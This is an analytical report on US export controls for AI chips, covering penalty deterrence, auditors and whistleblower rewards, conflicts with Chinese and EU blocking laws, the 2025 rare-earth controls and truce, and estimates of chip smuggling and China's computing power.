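Suppose a company buys $100 million of servers and sells them to a forbidden customer for 1.5 to 2 times what it paid. Its profit is $50 million to $100 million before other costs. If there is a 25% chance that BIS will impose the maximum civil penalty of $200 million, the expected penalty is $50 million. On average, the company breaks even if it sells at 1.5 times what it paid and gains $50 million if it sells at twice what it paid.

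| Chance of a penalty | Size of penalty | Average result at 1.5 times the price | Average result at 2 times the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $200 million | $0 | $50 million gain |
| 50% | $200 million | $50 million loss | $0 |
| 25% | $400 million | $50 million loss | $0 |
| 25% | $27 million, the same share as for Seagate | About $43 million gain | About $93 million gain |

For a company that can pay, doubling the chance of a penalty has the same effect as doubling the penalty. The last row shows that the maximum penalty matters little if BIS usually settles for much less.

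Delay also weakens the penalty as a deterrent. The inspector general found that BIS generally takes four to five years to investigate and close a case. If the company can earn 10% a year on its money, an expected penalty of $50 million five years from now costs it about $31 million today. The sale at 1.5 times the price then gains it $19 million on average.

A higher maximum penalty makes no difference to a company that cannot pay it. Suppose the reseller in the earlier example has assets of $20 million and bought the servers with borrowed money, which it repays from the sale. If it sells them at 1.5 times the price, BIS can take at most $70 million, including the profit, and the sale remains profitable on average unless the chance of a penalty is above 71%.

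These figures don't account for prison, which may deter a reseller's managers more than any fine if they travel or live in a country that would extradite them.

Schneier on Security's *It's Time for the Semiconductor Industry to Step Up* argues for much higher penalties and notes that TD Bank paid almost $2 billion for poor controls on money laundering. Higher penalties could make large manufacturers more careful. BIS could already seek more than Seagate paid, but it would need a new law to go beyond what Applied Materials paid. A better chance of detection would do more to deter resellers, and two proposals aim to provide it without many more BIS officers.

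### Accredited private auditors

Grunewald proposes requiring buyers of certain goods to hire a private export auditor to check that the goods stay where they should. BIS would accredit the auditors, approve their plans and penalise those that did not carry them out. It could make an audit a condition of a licence, or let companies that hire an auditor ship without a licence. Accounting firms could apply for accreditation, as could inspection companies such as SGS.

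Grunewald estimates that 70 inspections a month for every million AI chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, if auditors visited larger sites more often. The figure depends heavily on how concentrated the chips are. If a million chips were spread evenly over 140 sites, 420 random visits in six months would give each site a 95% chance of being visited at least once. With 1,000 sites, the chance would be about 34%.

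The estimated cost of inspections is $2.5 million a year per million chips, or about 0.005% of the chips' price. That is roughly $3,000 per inspection, which seems low for sending someone who can recognise a fake server to a foreign data centre. But even ten times that cost would be only 0.05% of the price.

Private auditors can arrange visits more easily than BIS officers, because the buyer can agree to them in its contract, whereas an official visit usually involves the host government. As with audits of customer screening, a buyer might choose a lenient firm, but BIS could repeat some inspections itself to catch this. Grunewald estimates that 6 to 14 BIS employees could run the programme, but he calls this highly uncertain.

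### Rewards for insiders

A reseller's employee may know about a diversion years before an inspector does. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would give whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines collected because of their information. The Senate passed it in May 2026 and sent it to the House, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. BIS would have to investigate credible reports within 60 days and update the whistleblower every 30 days. The bill would also forbid employers to retaliate and would fund the programme from the fines.

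The model is a programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, which has paid whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion. For a $100 million diversion with the maximum penalty, an informant could receive $20 million to $60 million. That is enough to persuade some people to risk their careers, and the risk that any employee might report a sale could deter resellers.

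Large rewards can also attract false or exaggerated reports, which a small agency would have to examine. The financial regulator deals with this by making informants swear that their information is true and banning those who file frivolous reports. A more serious problem is that BIS can pay a reward only if it collects a fine. An employee of Dell or TSMC could expect a reward, since either company can pay the fine. An employee of a small reseller in Malaysia might report a $100 million diversion, wait five years for the case to close, and receive nothing because the company has no money left. Congress could fix this by funding a minimum reward from fines in other cases, but the bill ties each award to the fines from the informant's own case.

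## When two countries' laws conflict: blocking laws, retaliation and the supplier in between

The United States can fine a foreign supplier for making a sale, and another government can penalise the same supplier for refusing to make it. China and the European Union both forbid companies to obey certain American rules, and in October 2025 China issued a far-reaching export control of its own. The governments disagree about how far one country's law may apply in another.

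### What international law allows

Under customary international law, the rules that states follow because they consider them binding, a state may regulate conduct abroad only if it has a genuine connection to that conduct. The accepted connections include:

- **territory**, when at least part of the conduct takes place in the state or, more controversially, when it has substantial effects there
- **nationality**, when the person or company belongs to the state
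- **the protective principle**, when the conduct threatens the state's security or basic functions, as counterfeiting its currency does.

States can also claim jurisdiction over crimes against their citizens and over a few universal crimes such as piracy, but these grounds give them little authority over the chip trade.

| US measure | Best ground | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A licence for a chip leaving Arizona | Territory | None |
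| A licence for a Taiwanese chip made with American tools | Protective principle | Many such chips pose no threat to the United States |
| Closing a foreign bank's account in New York | Territory | The aim is to change what the bank does abroad |
| A fine on a foreign bank whose only American link is a dollar payment | Territory | The payment passes through New York for only a moment |

Secondary sanctions are easier to defend legally than many people assume. Ruys and Ryngaert, in *Secondary Sanctions: A Weapon Out of Control?* (2020), argue that a state acts within its territorial sovereignty when it limits foreigners' access to its economy or financial system. No general rule entitles an Istanbul bank to an account in New York, so the United States can deny it one for serving Iran. The International Court of Justice took a similar view in 1986, when it found that an American trade embargo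 on Nicaragua did not breach the customary ban on intervention. Sanctions may still breach a trade treaty that guarantees access, and Ruys and Ryngaert doubt the legality of measures that go beyond refusing access.

The legality of fines based on dollar payments is more doubtful. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty and agreed to pay almost $9 billion, largely over dollar payments for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba. The blog post *How to Criticize U.S. Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Part II* argues that sanctions based solely on clearing dollars through American banks appear to violate customary law, and it makes the same argument about the foreign direct product rules. It also says that the Chinese foreign ministry has weakened its case by complaining about prosecutions that were not extraterritorial.

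The best defence of the foreign direct product rules is the protective principle. An AI chip can help a rival develop weapons, and a state does not have to wait until the weapons exist to act. But a sale of commercial chips between two foreign companies is a much more remote danger than the principle's traditional examples, such as forged passports and counterfeit money, which are direct attacks on the state. If strengthening a rival were enough, the principle would cover almost any trade, and China could use it against the United States. Even scholars who accept the defence think Washington should justify each use of the rules better than it does.

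Another possible defence is that a state may act against foreigners who help others evade its lawful controls. That would cover a Malaysian reseller who sends Nvidia servers to Shenzhen, but not SMIC when it makes a Huawei chip in Shanghai. It would also be a new ground of jurisdiction, which states have not yet accepted.

The American rules are therefore probably lawful when they close a bank account, defensible when they cover the fastest chips, and hard to defend when they cover an appliance controller sold to Huawei. A court is unlikely to settle the matter. China complained to the World Trade Organization about the chip controls in December 2022, and the United States replied that the organisation could not judge questions of national security. Teter (2026), in *Out of Control*, traces the first foreign direct product rule to 1959 and argues that its expansion increasingly conflicts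 with international and American law. However, Teter thinks companies are unlikely to sue and win.

### The EU blocking statute

The EU's 1996 blocking statute, Regulation 2271/96, forbids EU companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex and forbids courts in the EU to enforce foreign judgments based on them. A company that loses money because of those laws can sue whoever caused the loss. A company that would suffer serious harm by disobeying the United States can ask the European Commission for permission to comply.

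In 2018 the European Commission expanded the annex to the EU's blocking statute to cover the sanctions that President Trump was reimposing on Iran. The annex has never included the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), so a Dutch distributor that refuses to sell chips to Huawei because of the EAR does not violate the statute.

The leading case is *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in December 2021. The United States put Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank with a branch in Hamburg, back under sanctions in November 2018. Within two weeks Telekom Deutschland cancelled the branch's telephone and internet contracts. Telekom Deutschland's parent, Deutsche Telekom, earned about half its turnover in the United States.

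The court ruled that the ban on compliance applies even if no American authority has ordered the company to do anything. A company can normally end a contract without giving reasons. But if the evidence suggests that it was complying with a listed law, the company has to prove that it had another motive. If it cannot, a national court can cancel the termination, unless that would harm the company disproportionately. The national court should also consider whether the company asked the Commission for permission.

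Most large companies still follow American law because its penalties are much larger. Germany's maximum fine for breaching the statute is €500,000, less than 0.01% of what BNP Paribas paid. A company can also often find a genuine commercial reason to leave a sanctioned country. The French oil company Total gave up a large Iranian gas project in 2018 despite the statute. European governments then set up INSTEX, a payment channel for trade with Iran, but it completed only one transaction before they closed it in 2023.

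The EU has had more success through negotiation. In 1998 the United States waived sanctions on Total over an earlier Iranian investment, and successive presidents suspended the Helms-Burton lawsuits until 2019. In the 1990s the EU could bargain with a trade complaint as well as a blocking law.

### China's blocking laws

Jones Day's *Caught In The Crossfire* (2026) describes how China has added to its countermeasures since 2020. The table shows the main ones.

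| Chinese measure | Conduct it targets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable Entity List, 2020 | Cutting off or discriminating against Chinese companies | Listing of the American clothing company PVH in 2025 |
| Blocking rules, 2021 | Obeying a foreign measure that the commerce ministry has blocked | First order in May 2026 |
| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, 2021 | Helping to carry out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese people or companies | Lawsuits in Shanghai and Nanjing |
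| Decree 834, April 2026 | Interrupting normal business in a way that harms China's supply chains | Investigation procedures issued in June 2026 |
| Decree 835, April 2026 | Helping to carry out foreign measures that the justice ministry considers improper | Two findings against EU subsidy investigations |

The first blocking order concerned five refineries that the United States had sanctioned over Iranian oil. Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) explains that the order also binds the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies, regardless of head-office policy. A subsidiary may not refuse business, stop supplies or freeze assets solely to comply with the American sanctions, according to CTILS's *China Continues to Develop its Anti-sanctions Toolkit and Put Them into Action* (2026). It can ask the ministry for an exemption.

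China does not appear to have issued such an order against the American chip controls. The November 2026 rule on remote access could be a target for one, because the blocking rules cover foreign measures that restrict Chinese companies' normal trade with third countries. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry accused the United States of interfering in that kind of trade and threatened countermeasures.

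The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law can hurt a supplier without any order. In October 2022 a Hong Kong subsidiary of Hikvision, a Chinese camera maker on the US Entity List, hired the Singapore carrier Ocean Network Express to ship equipment to Panama. The subsidiary said some of the goods were going on to Venezuela and Nicaragua but would not identify the final users. The carrier decided the American legal risk was too high and returned the cargo to Shanghai.

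The Shanghai Maritime Court ordered the carrier to pay for the entire cargo, worth about 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000), plus interest. The court applied the Chinese law even though the contract specified Singapore law and neither party to it came from mainland China (Morrison Foerster, 2026). No American authority had ordered the carrier to return the goods, but the court held that acting out of fear of American penalties also counted as helping to enforce them (HSF Kramer, 2026). China's Supreme People's Court published the judgment as a model case in June 2026.

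A compliance officer would find it hard to say what the carrier did wrong, because a customer's refusal to name the end user is a red flag under the American rules.

China can enforce such a judgment most easily against a company with property there. In a dispute in Nanjing over an unpaid instalment of about 84 million yuan, the court froze the foreign company's ship before the parties went to mediation, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). A distributor with no assets, staff or customers in China faces much less risk.

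Decree 835 adds heavier penalties. Foreign companies that help carry out an improper measure can be put on a "Malicious Entity List" and face frozen assets, trade bans and limits on data transfers. As of August 2026, CMS's *State Council Decree 835* (2026) found no public use of the list and no example of how the government handles exemption requests.

### The rare-earth controls of October 2025

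China also copied the American method of controlling foreign-made goods. Rare earths are a group of metals with many uses in electronics, and China refines nearly all of the scarcer ones. Dysprosium helps the magnets in electric motors stay strong at high temperatures. Chipmakers use others in sputtering targets, blocks of material from which a machine deposits thin films on a wafer.

On 9 October 2025 the commerce ministry announced controls on certain magnets, targets and parts containing the magnets. MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) would have required a Chinese licence to ship such goods between two foreign countries in any of these cases:

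- Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the value of a foreign-made item
- a foreign company had made the item from Chinese rare earths with Chinese refining or magnet technology
- the item itself came from China.

These tests resemble the American de minimis rule, foreign direct product rules and controls on US-origin goods. Under the notice, China would also in principle deny licences to any subsidiary in which a company on its control lists held at least 50% of the shares. BIS had published its own 50% rule, the Affiliates Rule, ten days earlier.

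Suppose a Japanese company sells a $2,000 motor to a Korean maker of chipmaking tools, and the motor's magnets contain $4 of Chinese dysprosium. The Chinese share is 0.2%, so the sale would have needed a licence from Beijing. To reach the usual American threshold of 25%, the motor would need $500 of controlled content. For some chipmaking tools, though, the American threshold is zero, which is lower than China's.

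The ministry planned to review licence applications case by case for goods used to make logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, memory with 256 or more layers, and AI with potential military uses. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix would have depended on those reviews for some supplies. Each seller also had to give the next buyer a written compliance statement. This would have told customers about the Chinese licence requirement, but they would still have had to trace tiny amounts of metal through several suppliers.

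China's legal claim over the Japanese motor is at least as weak as the American claim over an appliance controller. Decree 835 (Xinhua, *Regulations on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction*, 2026) criticises foreign jurisdiction that lacks an appropriate connection, but it also claims Chinese jurisdiction over conduct abroad that has an appropriate connection with China. It contains no test that would allow China's 0.1% rule but forbid the American rules.

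### The Busan truce

Trump responded to the October controls by threatening a 100% tariff on Chinese goods and a ban on exports of critical software, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The United States agreed to suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year, and China agreed to suspend the October controls. Most of the rare-earth notice had not yet taken effect.

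In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the US and Chinese governments had extended the truce to 10 January 2027, Mondaq (2026) reports. BIS and the Chinese commerce ministry published the matching extensions in November.

The exchange is good evidence that a threat to suppliers can change US policy, since BIS gave up a rule it had only just introduced. But China was also facing a very large tariff, so the rare-earth controls do not fully explain the agreement. Both countries kept their older controls. China still required licences for the seven rare earths it had restricted in April 2025, and the United States still barred sales of its best AI chips to China.

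China separately extended its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, this time until 27 January. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) cites American government estimates that China produced 99% of the world's primary gallium in 2025. China still bans exports for American military use, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

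By late November the truce was under strain. The United States had issued its remote-access rule days before another Trump–Xi meeting, then announced plans for a 20% tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity. If the suspensions lapse in January, a Japanese motor maker might have to check who owns its customers to comply with US rules, and also check its magnets to comply with Chinese ones.

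### A Korean memory maker with a plant in China

Suppose a Korean company makes ordinary memory chips at a plant in China. Like the real Korean plants there, the plant needs an annual US licence for its American tools and parts. Suppose BIS also requires, as a condition of the 2027 licence, that the plant stop supplying a Chinese server maker on the Entity List and that the company give BIS the plant's customer records.

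The server maker could sue under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, as Hikvision's subsidiary did. The commerce ministry could investigate the company under Decree 834 for interrupting normal business. Sending the records abroad might also violate Chinese data law.

Giving up the plant would be very expensive. All About Industries' *Samsung, SK Hynix, and TSMC Adjust Chip Manufacturing Strategies* cites a TrendForce estimate that SK Hynix would make 35% to 40% of its DRAM in China in 2025. Assume the plant in this example earns $3 billion a year, including $150 million from the server maker.

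| Option | Direct cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Obey BIS | $150 million a year in lost profit, and possibly damages | China restricts the company's trade and investment |
| Keep supplying the customer | None at first | BIS ends the licence and penalises the company |
| Ask BIS to drop the condition, or China for an exemption | Legal fees and delay | Both refuse, and both now know about the conflict |
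| Let the contract expire and sell to others | Little, if other buyers pay as much | A Chinese court infers the real motive from company records |
| Sell the plant or move production | Up to $3 billion a year until a new plant opens | China treats the move as harm to its supply chains |

Zhong Lun's *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security* (2026) warns that China might treat moving a production line to South-East Asia as an interruption of normal business.

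Consider the first two options. If either government could cost the company a year of the plant's profit, and the company puts the chance of serious action at 10% for China and 40% for BIS, then:

- obeying BIS costs $150 million + 0.1 × $3 billion = $450 million
- continuing to supply costs 0.4 × $3 billion = $1.2 billion.

Since $150 million is 5% of $3 billion, obeying BIS is cheaper if the chance that BIS acts is more than 5 percentage points higher than the chance that China does. The American threat may be larger than this, because BIS could cut off tools for the company's plants in Korea. China could respond by restricting rare earths for those plants, which would narrow the gap.

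I expect most companies to combine the cheaper options, asking BIS to change the condition and letting the contract run out in the meantime. A better condition would limit what the plant can produce without restricting its customers. A company that never buys a new machine has not broken a contract or singled out a Chinese buyer, so a Chinese plaintiff would have a much weaker case. CTILS advises companies to record their business reasons for such decisions. Those records help only if the reasons are true, because internal emails about BIS could contradict them in court.

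### Replacing American technology

The Korean company would not face this dilemma if its plant used no American technology. Critics of the controls argue that each extension of US jurisdiction gives foreign companies another reason to remove American parts and tools, which would eventually shrink that jurisdiction.

The satellite industry provides a precedent. After the United States put commercial satellites under its strict arms-export rules in 1999, the European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space offered models that it said had no controlled American parts and could fly on Chinese rockets. Customers bought several, but American investigators later found that a supplier had provided controlled parts for some of them, even though the company was trying to avoid American components.

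In China, the government is driving much of the replacement. Decree 834 directs companies to make their core technologies "safe and controllable". Reuters reported in December 2025 that officials were requiring chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had by then fallen from 95% to almost nothing. This was partly because Washington had banned exports of the best chips to China and Beijing had told its largest technology companies not to buy Nvidia's chips.

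It is hard to say how much of this the American controls caused. China set up a large state fund for its chip industry in 2014, years before BIS listed Huawei. The controls probably made the effort more urgent, and they gave Chinese chipmakers a reason to accept worse domestic tools they would once have rejected. Chinese companies also bought far more foreign equipment in 2024 than in 2022. This doesn't show that they weren't trying to replace it, because companies preparing to lose their suppliers would also stockpile.

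There is much less sign of companies replacing American technology outside China. No leading foundry there appears to have removed its American equipment, and ASML still relies on its American-made light sources. Replacing only some American machines also brings little legal benefit under the foreign direct product rules, because a single essential American machine can be enough to keep a factory's chips under the EAR.

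This makes sudden replacement unlikely while American tools are the best available, but it could also mean that the United States loses jurisdiction abruptly. Once a factory can replace its last American machine, its owner has a strong reason to do so. Suppliers of mature chips will probably reach that point first, since Chinese and Japanese companies already make many of the tools they need.

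## What the controls have achieved: evidence on smuggling, supply and cost

The controls on AI hardware are meant to leave China with less computing power than it would otherwise have. Nobody can observe how much China would have without the controls, so researchers count the chips smugglers bring in, the chips China makes and the money suppliers lose.

To add up different models, researchers convert each chip into H100-equivalents, usually by dividing its speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. A B200, a newer Nvidia chip, counts as about 2.5 H100s.

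### Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling

The most detailed estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that 660,000 H100-equivalents of computing power had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

Epoch AI combined two methods, one of which starts outside China with chips that left the lawful supply chain. According to allegations in court cases and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, about 157,000 chips were diverted or went missing, with computing power equal to 282,000 H100s. The Super Micro prosecution and the Megaspeed investigation account for 89% of that computing power. The Megaspeed figure is the difference between the 136,000 chips the company reportedly imported and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia found at its sites. Epoch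 AI allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

Epoch AI then reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, and divided it by the share of smuggling it thinks comes to light. It assumed a median share of 25%, with a 90% range of 10% to 80%, although a footnote gives the upper end as 60%. The table shows how the estimate changes with this share if, for example, 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China.

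| Share of smuggling that comes to light | Implied total (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,500,000 |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 |
| 80% | 187,500 |

Epoch AI's own median by this method was about 530,000. The assumed 25% is based on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, where catching one offender can reveal years of earlier offences. Chip smuggling may be similar, but there is no direct evidence of how much of it investigators find.

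The other method counts sellers in China, where selling restricted chips is legal and sellers have to be visible enough to find customers. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the chips each one handles, then divided by those sellers' share of the trade. For example, if 75 sellers each moved 1,500 chips a year and handled 82% of the trade, the total would be 75 × 1,500 ÷ 0.82, or about 137,000 chips a year. Journalists had found 70 to 100 sellers but spoken to only a minority of them, and Epoch AI's range for one seller's annual volume is about 200 to 12,000 chips. This method gave a median estimate of about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

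Epoch AI averaged the two results, giving more weight to the one based on court cases and investigations. Averaging narrows the range, which is justified only if the two methods have different sources of error. Both rely on press investigations and include some of the same smugglers, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the published interval.

The estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, because that hardware never enters China and American rules generally allowed such rentals until November 2026.

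CNAS had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range of roughly 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI's figure for that year is 169,000, but Epoch AI borrowed much of CNAS's method, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent. CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The quantities on offer implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but sellers may exaggerate, and several may advertise the same chips.

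Smuggling seems to have grown as the controls tightened. Allen told a House committee in *Written Testimony* that there was no public evidence of large-scale Nvidia smuggling before October 2023, but that industry sources described large operations by early 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds from 2024 to 2025, and that their computing power tripled because smugglers also switched to newer models.

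### Customs records, contracts and recent cases

Customs records provide a way to check press reports of smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap because smugglers have to hide the destination from Malaysian officials but have less reason to hide the origin from Chinese officials. At $250,000 for a server with eight H100s, the $3.2 billion difference would pay for about 102,000 chips.

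Some of the gap may have innocent causes. Two countries can classify the same goods differently or disagree about the origin of a shipment that passed through a third port. Customs codes also don't show whether a server contains AI chips.

In September 2026 C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, published a study of three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips reach China.

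| Route | What C4ADS found | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes | 56 chips worth $1.7 million, July 2025 to January 2026 | When the chips entered China |
| Shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia | 50 shipments worth $13.4 million, 2023 to 2025 | Who finally used the chips |
| Companies with hidden owners | Possible Chinese ties among the owners of Megaspeed, which imported $4.6 billion of hardware | How many of those chips, if any, went to China |

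The purchases and shipments add up to $15.1 million, enough for about 600 H100s at $25,000 each, or less than 0.1% of Epoch AI's central estimate. The two results are compatible because C4ADS counted only chips that public records named explicitly. Its study is much better evidence of how the trade works than of its size.

Even the documented purchases are hard to interpret. In a fact sheet on the same contracts, C4ADS describes a tender in which Shanghai Maritime University sought two A800s and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely. Nvidia could lawfully sell both models to China until late 2023, so the supplier might have been offering old stock. Vietnam has a chip-testing industry, so some shipments through the country may also have been for testing. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports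 that one Hong Kong company traded $8.7 million of chips on a single day in March 2025, so a few large deals can dominate such figures.

In November 2026, the technology publication The Information alleged that a network linked to Megaspeed had moved about 240,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. Reuters could not verify this, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. If the allegation is true, this network moved more chips than all the cases in Epoch AI's database combined, and the total number of smuggled chips is probably in the upper part of Epoch AI's estimated range.

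The evidence is firmer for one rack of 72 Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte matched the rack's serial numbers to one it had delivered to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. Gigabyte said it had the necessary export permits and a signed agreement against diversion.

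Malaysian customs officers have intercepted some shipments. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* reports that they linked one network to seizures worth over $25 million. That is less than 1% of the gap in the trade records, though the seizures and the records cover different periods. On 3 December, three weeks after resigning as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, according to The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*.

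### How much computing power China has

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology, adds smuggled chips to the other sources of China's computing power.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
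| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk writer worked backwards from the computing power that Chinese AI models need and reached almost the same total. The agreement is more convincing because the writers compared results only after finishing. Still, ChinaTalk claims accuracy only to within a factor of ten.

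Rentals are the largest source, but also the least certain because the estimate includes a multiplier to account for unidentified data centres. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use these chips for large-scale training because sending data over long distances causes delays. That doubt seems overstated, since a company can run the whole training job at the foreign site. The White House adviser Michael Kratsios said in 2026 that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had accessed high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand.

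Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power depend on whether they count smuggled and rented chips. Epoch AI's figure of just over 5% for Chinese companies, given in the background section, excludes both. Epoch AI more recently estimated from customs and production records that about 10% of AI computing power since 2022 ended up in China. ChinaTalk's total, which includes rented chips, is about 14%.

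The chips from Chinese companies also contain foreign components. Huawei's Ascend 910C accounts for more than half of these chips' combined computing power, and Epoch AI's report on Huawei cites a teardown that found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix inside it. The dies that Sophgo ordered from TSMC and the Korean memory that China stockpiled may therefore have given China about as much computing power as smuggled Nvidia chips did.

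### Huawei's output and the memory shortage

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. It based this estimate on the memory available for each chip model.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | A slower type than HBM, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
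| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese company |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only 16% of these 1.5 million chips would use Chinese HBM. Together, the chips would provide 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia.

Huawei's designs also point to a memory shortage. The 950PR has as much memory as the 910C but only half the bandwidth, and Huawei designed it for the stage of running a model that depends least on bandwidth. Cheaper memory can make sense for that work even when HBM is plentiful. But Huawei scheduled the HBM version of the chip for late 2026, when CXMT was due to be producing more HBM.

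Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to run out in 2026. If Huawei then used only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as its Chinese suppliers provided in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

The memory control will probably matter less over time. Epoch AI's forecast uses SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT will raise HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM would then shrink from 73 to 11 times, while its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from 2.7 to 9 times. Much of the advantage in computing power per gigabyte comes from equipment controls, which keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China.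 Epoch AI expects TSMC's best process to fit about twice as many transistors per square millimetre as SMIC's through 2030.

Such forecasts can be badly wrong. In July 2025 the chairman of a House committee on China cited an estimate that SMIC would make 200,000 Ascend 910B chips that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*. Epoch AI now puts Huawei's output for 2025 at four times that number. The two figures measure different things, since Epoch AI's includes chips with dies from TSMC, but the lower one would greatly understate China's total supply.

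H100-equivalents also do not account for software, which is a serious weakness for Huawei. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia because even Huawei's engineers could not complete a training run. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* says that using Huawei chips delayed DeepSeek's next model. However, the measure undervalues chips with high memory bandwidth. Epoch AI puts Huawei's likely 2028 output at 3.2% of Nvidia's by memory bandwidth, compared with 1% in H100-equivalents.

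### American limits and Chinese limits

China would have more computing power if its own government allowed more imports. Chinese buyers spent almost $18 billion on Nvidia's H20 chip before the United States restricted it in April 2025. The United States lifted the restriction that July, but the Chinese government then discouraged purchases, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings call. The Chinese government probably caused most of the fall, though the H20 also faced more Chinese competition by then.

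The H200 is a less clear case. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that from December 2025 to May 2026 the Commerce Department approved the sale of 879,000 H200s and similar AMD chips to China, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship. An H200 is as fast as an H100 and the AMD chip is faster, so the approved chips alone would have matched Huawei's expected output for 2026. But in July a Commerce official said very few had shipped, and Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

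Both governments contributed to that result. China restricted purchases, and the United States attached strict conditions to its approvals. It had also not approved the other 2.5 million chips, though some applications may have been pending and buyers may have asked for more than they needed.

Analysts do not appear to have calculated what share of China's shortage each government caused, and the share varies by product. American controls are the main obstacle to buying Blackwell chips, which the United States does not license for China. They are also the main cause of the HBM shortage, because Chinese companies were stockpiling foreign HBM until the control took effect and presumably would have kept buying it.

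Nvidia's argument that the controls push buyers towards Huawei has some support. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*. McGuire argues in *China’s AI Chip Deficit* that the controls should stay because Huawei cannot catch up. The two arguments are compatible, because the controls can give Huawei more customers and still leave China with less computing power. Huawei's revenue is also a poor measure of how much it can produce.

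### Russia's electronics imports

The measures against Russia are a useful comparison because they began in 2022 and cover much simpler goods. The KSE Institute in Kyiv estimated that Russia imported about $8.8 billion of high-priority goods in the first ten months of 2023, only about 10% less than before the full-scale invasion. Direct sales from Europe and America had collapsed, but traders in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the UAE made up most of the difference.

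These dollar figures do not account for a large rise in prices. The Finnish institute BOFIT found that between 2021 and 2024, Chinese sellers raised their prices for export-controlled goods by an average of 87% for Russian buyers and 9% for buyers elsewhere. A budget that bought 100 components in 2021 would have bought about 53 in 2024 (100 ÷ 1.87). Some of the increase may reflect Russian buyers switching to better products, which would raise the average price.

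In December 2023 the United States threatened foreign banks with sanctions. This reduced trade again for some months, but traders kept finding new routes, including one through Kyrgyzstan.

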